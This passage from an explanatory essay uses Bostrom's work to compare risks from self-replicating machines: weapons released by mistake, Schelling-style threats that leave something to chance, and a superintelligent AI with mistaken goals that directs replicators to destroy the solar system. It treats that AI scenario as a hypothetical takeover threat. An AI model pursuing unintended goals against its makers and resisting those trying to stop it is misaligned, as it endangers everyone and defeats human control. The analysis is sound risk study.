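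A government might even deliberately make an accidental release more likely. Bostrom mentions the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state cannot credibly threaten to release replicators that would kill its own people along with the enemy's. But it could loosen its controls during a crisis, raising the risk of an escape to give the other side a reason to back down.

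An AI system with mistaken goals is also hard to classify as deliberate or accidental. Bostrom's superintelligence destroys the solar system because its makers mistakenly turned a means into an end, so the disaster is an accident from their point of view. But the system takes each step because it serves its goal. Investigators would look for the same failures as after an accident, such as hasty development or poor testing, but anyone trying to stop the system would have to contend with its plans.

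| Case | What people chose | What people did not intend | What directs the replicators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon released by mistake | To build and keep it | Its release | Their built-in routine |
| Threat that leaves something to chance | To make a release more likely | The release itself | Their built-in routine |
| AI system with mistaken goals | To build and run the system | The goals it acts on | The system's plans |

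The last column is the most useful for distinguishing the two risks. Human intentions can be mixed at every stage, but whether anything is still directing the replicators once they are loose usually makes a clear difference. If an AI system is directing them, defenders may do better to cut off its factories and computers than to chase the replicators one by one.

The distinction also helps show which evidence applies to which danger. Better factory safeguards would make grey goo less likely and a secret weapons programme would make it more likely, but neither would be much evidence about an AI system's goals. An experiment showing that AI systems tend to protect forests without being told to would be good news about self-directed disassembly, but it would give an army no reason to relax its security.
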